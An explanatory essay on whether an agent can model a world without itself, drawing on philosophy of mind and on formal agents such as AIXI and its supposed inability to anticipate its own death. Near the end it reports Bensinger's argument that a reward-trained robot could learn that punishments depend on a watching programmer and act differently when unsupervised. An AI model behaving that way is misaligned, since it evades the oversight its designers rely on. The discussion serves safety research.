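# Can an agent model a world in which it does not exist, and what does this mean for modelling its own death?

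## What would it mean to model a world without oneself?

A robot vacuum cleaner builds a map of the living room it works in. The map shows the walls, the sofa and the table legs, and usually a small dot for the robot. If the dot is deleted, the map still describes the same room but no longer shows where the robot is. The robot could also store a map of the living room as it would be if the family had never bought a robot, with dust under the sofa. That map has no dot because the room it describes has no robot in it. It is less clear how the robot could use this second map, since all its sensor readings came from a room with a robot in it.

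This question arises in philosophy and in agent foundations, the theory of what it is for a system to believe, choose and act. An agent is any system that receives observations, holds beliefs and chooses actions. A hypothesis is a possible description of how the world is, or of how the agent's observations arise, to which the agent gives a probability. People think about the years before their birth and after their death without obvious difficulty, and an engineer who fits a machine with an off switch may want the machine to model the switch correctly. The puzzle is how an agent can model a world without itself when it learns only from its own observations, and so seems always to be present in whatever it models.

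Philosophers have their own version of the dot. *What Are Centered Worlds?* (Liao, 2012) borrows a metaphor from the philosopher David Lewis in which a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, is like a map, and a centred world is like a map with an arrow marked "you are here". More exactly, a centred world consists of a world, a time and an individual (*Self-Locating Beliefs*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). The arrow represents the agent's self-location, meaning where, when or which thing in the world it is. A map with no arrow represents a world-only hypothesis.

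The arrow matters because people act on it. In John Perry's example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realizes the sack is his. He knew all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stops and fixes the sack only when he puts the arrow on himself. Perry also describes two hikers who agree on every fact about a bear attack. The one being attacked curls up into a ball, while the other runs for help.

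Lewis held that arrowed beliefs can replace plain ones, since to believe that pigs fly is to believe that one inhabits a world where pigs fly. This account gives an odd result for a world without oneself, because the believer would have to believe that it inhabits a world it is missing from. Daniel Nolan has objected that centred worlds cannot capture selfless desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two published replies to him, so the account is still in dispute.

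### How an ideal learner models its world

Formal theories of learning agents usually start from a loop between an agent and its environment. In each cycle of the loop described in Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Its policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the record of past actions and percepts.

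The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it starts with many hypotheses and gives each one a prior, its probability before any evidence. After each percept, the agent revises these probabilities by Bayesian updating. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the percept under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the robot gives 50% to a room with a rug and 50% to a room without one, and wheels slip 80% of the time on a rug and 20% on bare floor. If its wheels slip, its probability for the rug rises to 80%. If the percept had zero probability under a hypothesis, that hypothesis drops to zero, and no later percept can raise it.

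Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the priors should come from simplicity. His prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their world, describes this prior as the output of a universal computer whose program is chosen by coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

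AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, joins this prior to the loop. It considers all computable environments at once and picks the policy with the highest expected reward across them. In the form that *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the rule, with the notation slightly changed, it is

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

where ν runs over the environments, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν. (Strictly, the environments are semimeasures, probability-like functions whose values may add up to less than one.) No computer can run AIXI; it serves as a standard of comparison. It is also optimal only on average. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, no agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every single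 environment.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses, ν, is a rule that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. The program behind it may simulate a living room in full detail, with a bridge rule that translates states of the room into sensor readings, but its probability changes only according to the percepts it outputs. AIXI therefore never has a model of the world that leaves out its own position, because every hypothesis includes a place where the percepts arrive. Even a program that simulated a room without the robot would still have to output percepts for the agent to receive. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI's model of the environment to an object with a slot that the agent fits into.

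### Outside the world and inside it

The survey explains the slot with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, with no screen or controller to mark where she ends and the world begins. She is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself and rebuild herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

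Alexei is a Cartesian agent, meaning that the theory places him outside his environment. He interacts with it only by acting on it and observing it. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she models, and that world can change or destroy her.

AIXI belongs with Alexei. Hutter's loop puts the agent and the environment on two separate machines, and neither has access to the other's private work tape, so nothing that happens in the environment can wipe the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason: it takes its own policy as fixed, whatever the environment does. They add that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses it is able to consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the awkward consequence.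 If the real environment may contain another AIXI, then the real environment is not in the class, and theorems that assume it is there no longer apply. (The usual name for that assumption is realizability: the true world gets at least some prior probability.)

Other theorists start with an embedded agent, like Emmy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as one large computation that simulates the agent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence, but its simplicity helps with the present question. If the agent is some bits on a tape, then a world without the agent is simply a tape with other bits on it.

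A Cartesian agent is never in its environment, so in a sense every world it models is a world without it. Alexei, for example, does not appear in the game he plays. But the agent cannot leave out the channel that brings its percepts. An embedded agent has almost the opposite problem, because it has trouble including itself. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a fully detailed model of Emmy's world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, and therefore of the model in her head. Her head could not hold all of this. A model of a world without Emmy would avoid this regress, although it could still be far too big for her to store.

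### Three kinds of absence, four kinds of modelling

"A world without me" can mean three things. In a never-existed world, the agent is never present, though other observers may be, like the family in the living room with no robot. In a termination world, the agent exists for a while and then stops for good. Hutter (2003) gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then suddenly stops, with too little time to have learned to recharge. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) similarly defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. An observerless world, such as a universe of thin gas, never contains any observer, so it is a never-existed world for every agent.

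Distinguishing these worlds is useful because evidence bears on each differently. If an agent's end comes without warning, its observations so far are equally likely whether or not it will stop tomorrow, so no amount of past evidence can rule out a termination world. A never-existed world is inconsistent with the fact that this agent is observing something, although someone else in that world might be observing something similar. An observerless world contains no evidence, because nobody is there to have any.

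"Coherently model" is no clearer, since it can mean four things. It can mean that the description contains no contradiction. It can mean that the agent's hypothesis class can express the description, which consistency doesn't guarantee. AIXI's class, for example, contains only rules for producing percepts, and a consistent description of a room may not be such a rule. It can mean that the hypothesis has non-zero probability at a specified time, which matters because a hypothesis may start with a decent prior and fall to zero at the first percept. Or it can mean that the agent decides at least one thing differently because of the hypothesis, as people do with their own deaths whenever they write a will.

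These senses mostly build on one another, since an agent cannot assign probability to something it cannot express. Guiding choice may be an exception. Under updateless choice, an agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior, without first discarding the worlds its observations have ruled out, so a hypothesis whose probability has fallen to zero could still affect what it does. Three cases and four senses make twelve questions, which need not all have the same answer. For example, a proof that AIXI cannot express its own death would not settle whether the idea of that death contains a contradiction.

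### A toy world

The cases are easier to handle in a very small world, which has four cells in a row and lasts three time steps. At each step, each cell holds a rock (R), the agent (A), a second observer (B) or nothing (a dot). A sees whatever is in the cell to its right. B stays in cell 4 and sees cell 3. A history specifies what each cell holds at each step. The table has one history for each kind of absence and, for comparison, one in which A survives.

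| History | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Places where A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | `R A . B` | `R . A B` | `R . A B` | 3 |
| Termination | `R A . B` | `R . A B` | `R . . B` | 2 |
| Never-existed | `R . . B` | `R . . B` | `R . . B` | 0 |
| Observerless | `R . . .` | `R . . .` | `R . . .` | 0 |

In the termination history, an arrow for A could go in two places, cell 2 at step 1 or cell 3 at step 2. By step 2, A has seen an empty cell and then B, exactly as in the survival history, so it cannot tell which of the two histories it is in. B can tell one step later, when it looks at cell 3 and finds it empty. A also still has a decision to make at step 2, because it could go back to cell 2 if staying in cell 3 is what destroys it. In the never-existed history, A is never there to make a decision.

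If the agent knows that it is A, it has no place in the never-existed history. But if it has only observed one empty cell and does not know whether it is A or B, it might be B in a world that never had an A, because B also sees an empty cell at step 1 in this history and in the two above it. Lewis imagined two gods in a similar position, who know every fact about their world but do not know which of the two they are. The observerless history contains no observers, so the agent has no place in it even if it does not know which one it is.

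The grid resembles a small version of the one that Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, use to define action and perception inside simple simulated universes. They treat an agent as a pattern that occurs in a history when the cells hold the right values. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains why he prefers patterns to the usual loop, using the example of the glider, a small shape that crawls across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulated universe of black and white cells. A glider can turn up in one history and be missing from another, and Biehl wants any definition of an agent to allow for that. The usual loop does not, because it identifies the agent with a fixed set of variables, and a variable always has some value. The difficulty is absence rather than movement, since one can pick out different cells at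 different steps to follow an agent that moves. In the toy world, an agent defined as "whatever is in cell 2 at step 1" exists in all four histories, as an empty cell in two of them, whereas an agent defined as the pattern A can be missing.

Absence is also easy to express with patterns. Four possible contents in twelve positions give 16,777,216 histories, most of them absurd, with several A's at once or rocks that appear and disappear. Of these, 531,441 contain no A, and 4,096 contain neither A nor B. An agent that spread its prior evenly over all the histories would initially assign a probability of about 3.2% to never having existed.

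A Cartesian agent in the same world would instead use hypotheses that list what it will see, given what it does. For three steps, each list has three entries, such as "empty, B, B" in the survival history. The termination history provides only two of the three entries, and the never-existed and observerless histories provide none, so these lists cannot distinguish a world containing only B from a world containing nobody.

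## Is the thought of one's own non-existence self-defeating?

Several thinkers have held that nobody can coherently think of a world in which they do not exist, even though such a world seems easy to describe. If they are right, the problem arises whichever formal theory we choose, because there is no coherent thought of the agent's absence for a class of hypotheses to include.

### The spectator at the funeral

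In *Reflections on War and Death*, Freud (1915) asked why people agree that everyone must die but behave as if this were not true. Part of his answer was that people cannot imagine their own deaths, because whenever they try, they are still there as spectators. The philosopher Stephen Cave, quoted in The Marginalian (2013), gives a modern version of this argument, in which someone who pictures their own funeral, or even the dark void of death, is still present as the virtual eye doing the picturing.

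The argument has these steps:

1. To imagine my own absence, I have to imagine a scene that I am missing from.
2. To imagine a scene is to imagine observing it.
3. The observer in the scene I imagine is me.
4. So I am present in every scene I imagine.
5. So I cannot imagine my own absence.

Freud took this to support the psychoanalytic claim that nobody, at bottom, believes in their own death. That is a claim about human psychology. To conclude from it that the thought of one's own non-existence is incoherent, one would also have to show that whatever a person cannot imagine makes no sense.

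George Berkeley made a similar argument about trees to show that ordinary things exist only in minds. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Hylas says that nothing is easier than to conceive of a tree that exists without anyone thinking of it. Philonous replies that Hylas has failed, because he is thinking of the tree himself. Few philosophers accept the argument. The usual objection is that it confuses a fact about Hylas with a fact about the tree he imagines. Hylas is thinking of the tree, but his thinking is not part of what he imagines. In the same way, a novelist can write about an island that, in the story, nobody ever writes about.

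The spectator argument also proves too much. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could imagine a friend alone in her kitchen, because the person imagining her would be there watching.

Bernard Williams discussed Berkeley's tree in "Imagination and the Self" and compared visual images with theatre and film. A film can show a castaway from a few yards away even though, in the story, nobody is standing there. The viewpoint is part of how the film presents the scene. So a person who imagines a scene may need a viewpoint on it but doesn't have to put an observer in it, which means step 2 is not true in general.

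### Imagining from the inside

The rule does hold for imagining from the inside, which always needs a conscious perspective. In *De Se Modal Illusions*, Weber distinguishes this kind of imagining, where one pictures having a skier's experiences, from imagining from the outside, where one pictures somebody skiing down a slope. Simon Blackburn had suggested that a person could imagine lying in their own coffin, stiff and experiencing nothing. Weber denies that anyone can imagine this from the inside, because there is no experience to simulate.

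Freud was right that people cannot imagine their own death from the inside. They cannot imagine dreamless sleep from the inside either, yet they spend part of most nights in it. Weber calls this an illusion of impossibility, because the first-person view makes something that happens all the time look impossible. The illusion is easy to correct, since one real case of unconsciousness refutes the claim that people cannot be unconscious.

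Even when an imagined scene contains an observer, that observer may not be the person imagining it. Williams's best-known example is imagining being Napoleon. In the description quoted in *Self to Self* (Velleman, 1996), the images are of the desolation at Austerlitz, seen by someone vaguely aware of a cocked hat and of a hand in his tunic. Williams thought that imagining this is something like playing a role, and that the scene contains Napoleon but not the person playing him. If so, anyone can imagine, from the inside, observing a world that doesn't contain them, by imagining being someone who lived before they were born.

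However, Ninan, in *Imagination and the Self*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with Williams's paper, has some sympathy for the naïve view that one really does imagine being identical to Napoleon. On that view, the imaginer is in the imagined scene at Austerlitz after all. Weber sides with Williams on this point, arguing that what is imagined in such cases does not automatically include the imaginer.

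Williams had a further worry, which matters more for modelling. Someone who imagines being Napoleon drops their own body, memories and history, and may conclude that they are really a bare "I" that could have had any body or none. But then, Williams wrote, one can no longer see "what would be subtracted from the universe by the removal of me". Ninan finds the passage confusing and has to reconstruct the reasoning. Still, it suggests a sensible requirement for any model of absence: the world with the agent should differ somewhere from the world without it. In the toy world of four cells, the two differ because agent A fills a cell while it exists. An agent that took itself to be a bare point of view could delete itself from its model without changing any cell.

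### The year 1066

In *Memento mori*, a review of Cave's book, Baggini grants that nobody can imagine being dead, since not experiencing is not an experience. But he says that conceiving of one's own non-existence is very easy, because one only has to think of the world in 1066.

This is enough to answer the claim that one's non-existence is literally inconceivable. It helps less with the never-existed world, because the history that includes 1066 later includes the reader. To conceive of a history that never includes the reader, one has to change something, for instance by supposing that the reader's parents never met. That doesn't seem any harder, since people do it whenever they remark on how unlikely their birth was.

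### Why it still feels difficult

In a 2007 article in *Synthese*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols took up the question of why a thought that seems so easy has struck so many people as impossible. He defended a qualified version of the claim that people cannot imagine their own non-existence. The obstacle arises when they try to imagine it in the first person. Nichols could still imagine a world without a philosopher called Shaun Nichols.

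Nichols argued that Freud's explanation fails because people can imagine things without also imagining that they perceive them. Berkeley's argument about the tree has the same problem. In Scientific American's *Never Say Die*, the psychologist Jesse Bering quotes Nichols as saying that to imagine his own non-existence he has to imagine perceiving or knowing about it, which sounds like an endorsement of Freud when read alone.

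His own explanation comes from cognitive theories of imagination. In the model he developed with Stephen Stich, a person imagines something by putting a premise into a "possible worlds box", and the mind fills in the scene with some of the person's beliefs. The premise can even be impossible. *Conceivability and possibility* reports that Nichols and Stich wanted the box to be able to hold the thought that there is a greatest prime number. On theories of this kind, the mind draws inferences from an imagined premise much as it would from a belief. Nobody could keep believing "I do not exist", because the believer's own thinking refutes it. When someone puts the same sentence into the box, the mind draws the same inferences and the imagining stalls, whether or not the person has imagined a spectator in the scene.

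Nichols thought this obstacle makes belief in immortality easier but doesn't compel it. A year later, in *Imagination and the I*, he used similar ideas to explain why people have different intuitions about thought experiments on the self when they consider them in the first person rather than the third. He concluded that some of these intuitions are no guide to what selves are.

### What people say about dead minds

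Bering tested a related idea in a 2002 study, in which 84 people read a one-page story about a man who dies suddenly. In the version he describes in Scientific American, the man is called Richard and his car hits a utility pole. Bering then asked whether Richard was still thinking about his wife, could still taste the breath mint he had eaten, and wanted to be alive. University of Arkansas' *Reading the Minds of the Dead* lists five types of psychological question, covering perception, emotion, desire, bodily feelings such as hunger, and states such as knowing and remembering. Bering also asked plainly biological questions, such as whether the man still needed to eat. Afterwards he used a questionnaire to sort the participants into six groups by their beliefs about the afterlife.

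Some participants, the "extinctivists", had said that the conscious personality ends for good when the body dies. Even so, 32% of their answers about emotions and desires implied that these continue after death, as did 36% of their answers about knowledge, memory and belief. Extinctivists and agnostics also took about twice as long to deny that thoughts and emotions continue as to deny that other states do. One extinctivist, who found the questions silly, said that of course Richard knows he is dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard sees that now.

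Bering explains the pattern by what he calls simulation constraints. Nobody knows what it is like to be dead, so people simulate it from their own experience and leave in the states they cannot imagine being without. They can imagine being without hunger because it comes and goes, but they are almost always thinking or feeling something.

A much larger study by Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, found more mixed results. They told 10,195 people in 24 countries about the death of a grandmother, with a doctor breaking the news in some versions and a priest in others. Only 5% said that she could still be hungry, while 42% said that she still knew things and 59% that she still loved. That last figure ranged from 28% in Turkey to 82% in China and Singapore. Yet in most countries the most common response was that all her states had stopped. The paper also cites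 Bering's study as showing that over half of extinctivists judged some mental states to continue. This may be consistent with his 32% and 36%, since those are percentages of answers rather than of people.

None of this makes the thought of one's own absence incoherent. The participants were judging someone else's death, so the results bear on one's own case only if people think about Richard by putting themselves in his place. The results show that people make mistakes when they reason about death. The extinctivist who said that Richard knows he is dead contradicted the belief he had ticked on the form, but that belief was itself consistent. If people can suppose that there is a greatest prime, they can also imagine something impossible, so being able or unable to imagine something seems a poor test of whether it is coherent.

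Bering is still right on one point, that nobody will ever know that they have died. But this limits only the dead person's evidence, since survivors can know that the person has died.

### "I do not exist"

The sentence "I do not exist" may still seem to defeat itself. The word "I" automatically refers to whoever is speaking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so anyone who says the sentence says something false. It does not follow that the speaker's non-existence is impossible.

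David Kaplan showed where that inference goes wrong in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, which starts from the sentence "I am here now". Earlier logicians had evaluated such sentences at an index, which lists a world, a person, a place and a time. If we admit only proper indices, where the person is at that place at that time in that world, then "I am here now" is true at every index, as it should be. But a sentence that is true at every index also counts as necessary, so the theory makes "Necessarily, I am here now" a logical truth. Kaplan objected that this is false, since he could have been working in his garden.

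His solution was to divide the work between two things that the index had run together. A context settles who is speaking and therefore what they have said. A circumstance is a way things might be, and one checks what they said against it. Write $a_c$ for the speaker in context $c$, and $w_c$ for the world of that context. Leaving out the time, the rules are

$$\text{“I exist” is true in } c \iff a_c \text{ exists in } w_c$$

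$$\text{“Necessarily, I exist” is true in } c \iff a_c \text{ exists in every possible world } w$$

The first condition always holds, because a context needs a speaker, but the second almost never does, because the speaker stays fixed while the world varies and most speakers don't exist in most worlds. So "I exist" is a logical truth but not a necessary one, as the encyclopedia entry *Kaplan, David (1933–)* describes Kaplan's result. Sider, in *Kaplan on Demonstratives*, lists "I might not have existed" among the ordinary sentences a theory of "I" has to handle, and Kaplan's theory makes it true.

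Suppose A says "I do not exist" at step 2 in the toy world. The claim that A does not exist is false in that history, but true in the history where A never existed and so could not have said it. Saying "I am not speaking" aloud is self-defeating in the same way, even though people can be silent.

Recorded messages complicate the rule that "I exist" is true whenever someone utters it. A person could record "I no longer exist" for a lawyer to play after the funeral. One can argue about whether the context is the moment of recording or of playing, but the listeners learn something true, which would be strange if the content were contradictory.

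### True in a world, true at a world

Kaplan's solution faces a deeper objection. In his solution, A says that A does not exist, and what A says is true of a world without A. But suppose that a proposition about A contains A, much as a set contains its members. Then the proposition would not exist in a world without A, and it is hard to see how it could be true there.

Alvin Plantinga turned this into an argument in the early 1980s, using Socrates as his example. Socrates might not have existed, so the proposition that Socrates does not exist might have been true. A proposition has to exist in order to be true. But if this proposition depends on Socrates for its existence, it exists only in worlds where he exists, and it is false in all of those, so it could never be true. Plantinga concluded that propositions about Socrates do not depend on Socrates for their existence. On his view, each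 individual has an essence, a property that only that individual could have, and this essence exists in every world, including those where the individual does not.

Robert Adams accepted the dependence but questioned the sense in which the proposition "might have been true". He distinguished truth in a world from truth at a world. A proposition is true in a world if it would have existed and been true had that world been actual. It is true at a world if it describes that world correctly, judged from the actual one. "Nobody has ever used a language" is true at a world of rocks and ferns, although that world contains no sentences. Likewise, "A does not exist" is true at the history in which A never existed, but not in it.

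On Adams's view, a world without A contains no propositions about A, so it does not contain the proposition that A could have existed. Had that world been actual, it would not have been true that A could have existed. Plantinga's view avoids this problem, but it requires belief in essences of people who never lived, which many philosophers find harder to accept.

It may not matter for modelling who is right. An agent that models a world without itself does so from its own world, where both it and any propositions about it exist. It only needs to describe the other world correctly from outside, and nobody in that world has to be able to think about the agent. Similarly, a historian can write that nobody in 1066 had heard of Napoleon, even though nobody alive then could have written that.

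Adams also thought of a possible world as a complete story, which represents a person's non-existence by omitting them. It need not contain the statement "this person does not exist". Freud also claimed that the unconscious cannot accept its own death because it has no negation, and death has only a negative content. But if Adams is right, a description can represent an absence without negation.

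But the omission represents absence only because the story is complete. A missing dot on an ordinary map may mean that the robot isn't in the room, or that nobody drew it. To conclude that the robot is absent, one must also know that the map shows every robot in the room. An agent with a partial model of its world therefore needs something extra to represent an absence, such as a note that the list of objects is complete.

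### Not now, not later, not ever

Lewis's theory of belief helps locate the remaining difficulty. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis holds that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. We can represent the property by the set of centred worlds (triples of an individual, a time and a world) whose marked individual has it. In Weber's example, the content of the belief "I am happy" is the set of all triples whose individual is happy at that time in that world. The belief is true if the believer's own triple is in the set.

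Put non-existence into the same form:

$$\{\langle i,t,w\rangle : i \text{ does not exist at } t \text{ in } w\}$$

If the marked individual has to exist at the marked time, this set is empty. Changing the time changes the result. With times in years, the belief "I will not exist in a hundred years" has the content

$$\{\langle i,t,w\rangle : i \text{ does not exist at } t+100 \text{ in } w\}$$

and this set contains practically everyone alive today.

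The ban on absent centres is optional, since we can define a triple whose individual is missing from its world. Kaplan excluded the corresponding indices because he held that no such context could occur. But lifting the ban would not allow anyone to have a true belief that they do not exist. Anyone who holds this belief exists while holding it, so their own triple would never be one of those the ban had excluded.

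The toy world can show the effect of tense if we add one more history, in which A arrives late. Cell 2 is empty at step 1, and A appears there at step 2 and moves to cell 3 at step 3.

| What A might think | Is it true at any centre? | Is the same claim about A true of any history? |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not exist now" | No | Yes, of the termination history at step 3 |
| "I will not exist at step 3" | Yes, for A at steps 1 and 2 of the termination history | Yes, of the termination history |
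| "I did not exist at step 1" | Yes, for A at steps 2 and 3 of the late-arrival history | Yes, of the late-arrival history |
| "I never exist" | No | Yes, of the never-existed history |

Every claim in the last column can be true. The first-person thought is a problem only when the absence includes the moment of thinking. Someone thinking about 1066 or about their own death can put the arrow at a time when they exist, and the rest of the history can include times when they don't. A world in which they never exist has no place for the arrow. They can still describe that world without one, but whether they should still give it any probability once they have observed something is a separate question.

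The agent can even believe that it never existed, as long as it does not know who it is. Suppose a man with amnesia reads a biography of himself, finds it far-fetched and decides that its hero never lived. Without realising it, he has come to believe of himself that he never lived. This belief is false but consistent, because its content includes many centred worlds, all centred on somebody other than the hero.

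This also explains what is wrong with picturing death as a dark void. Thomas Clark, whom Bering quotes, complains that people who call death "nothing" often turn the nothing into a condition and then place the dead person in it. Weber describes an imagined life from the inside as a sequence of centred contents, and thinks that people can imagine it stopping at any point. For example, one can imagine being Julius Caesar, then being reborn as Angela Merkel, then coming to an end halfway through her second term as Chancellor. A life that ends at step 2 is a sequence with two entries, and people who picture a dark void after it mistakenly add a third entry for a time when there is no centre.

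Weber compares the person imagining to a film director, who can stop the film at will. But a director can stop filming while the character lives on. Someone who imagines skiing for five seconds and then thinks about lunch has not imagined the skier's death. The imagined scenes are the same whether the character dies or the imagining just stops. To make them depict an ending, the person has to add the claim that nothing comes after them. That claim comes from outside the scenes, just as the reader of a map has to know that the map is complete.

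## Why is the standard ideal agent said to be unable to believe in its own death?

A person imagining their own death has to suppose that no experience follows it. AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, seems unable to suppose this because each of its hypotheses is a rule for producing percepts. Its critics say that it would expect more percepts whatever happened to the machine running it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, illustrated the criticism with an anvil. Suppose engineers could somehow build AIXI, put it in a robot and reward the robot for scientific discoveries. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. The robot has many hypotheses about what its camera will show while the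 anvil falls and afterwards, but none of them makes its choices depend on the computer running it.

### Three claims about AIXI

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) makes the case at length in a dialogue. A character called Rob speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and an invented opponent called Xia defends AIXI. The case contains three claims that are not equally strong.

One reason is that AIXI is uncomputable, so it is missing from its own class of computable hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at its actions that always settles on the right answer. A version that accepts slightly less than the best reward is limit computable. AIXItl is computable, but it is also missing from its own hypotheses because it is longer than its own length limit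 allows.

Xia replies that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as large as one. This seems right, since nobody needs an exact simulation of a computer to predict that an anvil will flatten it, and AIXI could predict the wreckage in detail. But AIXI cannot connect the wreckage to its own choices. As Wyeth (2025) puts it in a footnote to *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." When AIXI plans, it picks the best action now on the assumption that it will also pick the best action at every later step, and it does not account for the possibility that it will no longer be choosing.

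Bensinger also claims that AIXI cannot learn from the deaths of others. People infer from other people's deaths that they will die too, because they take themselves to be the same sort of thing. AIXI might learn to predict to the second when each of a hundred similar robots will stop moving, but it has no hypothesis in which it is a robot like them. According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would still avoid the anvil, since people believed for centuries in immaterial souls and mostly managed fine. Other defenders add that a robot with a camera can watch its own hand write, and would soon model its body as the thing that moves when it acts.

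One weakness of the comparison with people is that people feel pain. People who can't feel it do blind themselves or lose limbs to wounds they never noticed, so pain may protect believers in souls from such injuries. Wyeth agrees that it would be wise to give AIXI a signal like pain.

The remaining claim, about simplicity, matters most because it is meant to show that AIXI would go wrong even if someone added death to its hypotheses.

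### Is death always the more complicated hypothesis?

Xia proposes two ways to let AIXI represent its own death. If its percepts are made of 0s and 1s, the first uses 2 to stand for DEATH and deletes every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2. The second admits programs that halt as hypotheses. Bensinger replies that for any program that fits the percepts so far and then prints DEATH, some simpler program fits them equally well and then carries on as before. Halting programs have the same problem, because the instruction to halt takes extra bits. An agent that has only ever received 0s and 1s would therefore never strongly expect a 2.

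To test this on a short sequence, suppose the agent has received 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. In the programming language Python, `while 1:print("01")` prints this pattern for ever and is 19 characters long (ignoring line breaks). `print("01"*3)` prints it three times and stops, and is only 13 characters long. The program that stops is simpler because a Python program halts when it runs out of instructions, and needs a loop to keep going. If the agent measured simplicity by the length of Python programs, at eight bits a character, it would put the chance of the sequence ending right now at roughly one in seven, because the programs that stop after four to nine repeats are just as short as the one that stops after three. The loop becomes the shorter program only when the number of repeats reaches eight digits.

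So "always" is too strong, since the answer depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Bensinger's claim holds up better in the long run. The length of the shortest program for something differs between two general-purpose languages by at most a fixed amount, while the description of the exact step at which everything stops tends to get longer as the agent ages. An old agent will therefore give little probability to dying at this particular step for no particular reason.

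But the robot needs a reason to expect its own death, namely the anvil. Xia's best example is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, after which a good predictor should expect 2 and then zeros for ever. Bensinger accepts this example, but he thinks endless zeros are a much milder surprise than DEATH, which he compares to meeting the word PINEAPPLE after a lifetime of numbers. He adds that lives don't usually count down like this. By the time the robot reaches a cliff edge, it has a long, messy past in which every run of zeros and every punishment eventually ended. Similarly, someone who had been cut and burnt in strange ways while trying to make toast would not conclude that the universe will end if they try again.

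A fairer comparison is between two programs that both simulate the whole laboratory and have both been right so far. One outputs the camera's picture at every step, while the other does so only while the robot's computer is intact and outputs DEATH afterwards. If the extra condition takes 20 bits, the second program starts out about a million times less likely than the first. The robot's percepts can't narrow that gap, because its computer has been intact for as long as it has been receiving them. On this comparison, Bensinger is right. He proposes replacing AIXI's fixed link between programs and percepts with bridge hypotheses, which the agent can revise as it learns how its experiences depend on the physical world.

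But even the simpler program has to report something after the anvil lands, and if the anvil has also smashed the camera, a dark picture is an obvious candidate.

### Teaching the robot to be careful

Xia would rather change AIXI's rewards than its hypotheses. The programmers could lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil, and raise it as the robot backs away from a volcano. The robot would then avoid danger without needing to understand death.

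Bensinger gives several reasons why punishing a robot for approaching danger may not keep it safe. Some dangers give no warning until it is too late. Punishing a robot for going near cliffs works well if its job is to cure cancer, but badly if its job is to rescue climbers. The robot would also learn what its programmers think is deadly, so it wouldn't fear an exotic danger that it expected them to miss. Because it has only had small, brief punishments, it might still jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. Finally, it may notice that a programmer's hand moves towards a button just before each punishment. It would then suspect that cliffs are harmless when no programmer is around, and walking near an unsupervised cliff would confirm this.

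Defenders of AIXI have a decent reply to part of this. A rule such as "damage to this body reduces reward" is shorter than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks but leaves out anvils, so a learner that prefers short rules should extend its caution to new dangers. Bensinger concedes that after eight deadly things, AIXI would probably predict the ninth. The programmer's control of the rewards is a harder problem, because a better predictor will discover it sooner.

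Xia also suggests that AIXI's planning horizon might stand for death, since AIXI ignores rewards beyond it. But the programmer sets the horizon in advance, and an anvil may fall earlier. Another idea is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after the signs of imminent death. This would help a great deal, but no one can list every camera image that a robot might see just before it dies. A third proposal is to start the robot off in a simulated hell, so that it expects to go back there if it loses its body. Bensinger thinks this fails whether or not the robot tests that belief. If it is too frightened to test it, the fear may spread to harmless things. If it does investigate, it will work out that humans kept it in the simulated hell for a while, and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

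### A black screen for ever

One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument denied any real distinction between receiving no more percepts and receiving the same one for ever, such as a black picture with a fixed reward, which could be the worst possible. AIXI already considers every computable environment, including those where the picture goes black permanently. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, may do something fatal before it has learned not to, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. AIXI also does not seek out danger, since it explores only when the information seems worth the lost reward.

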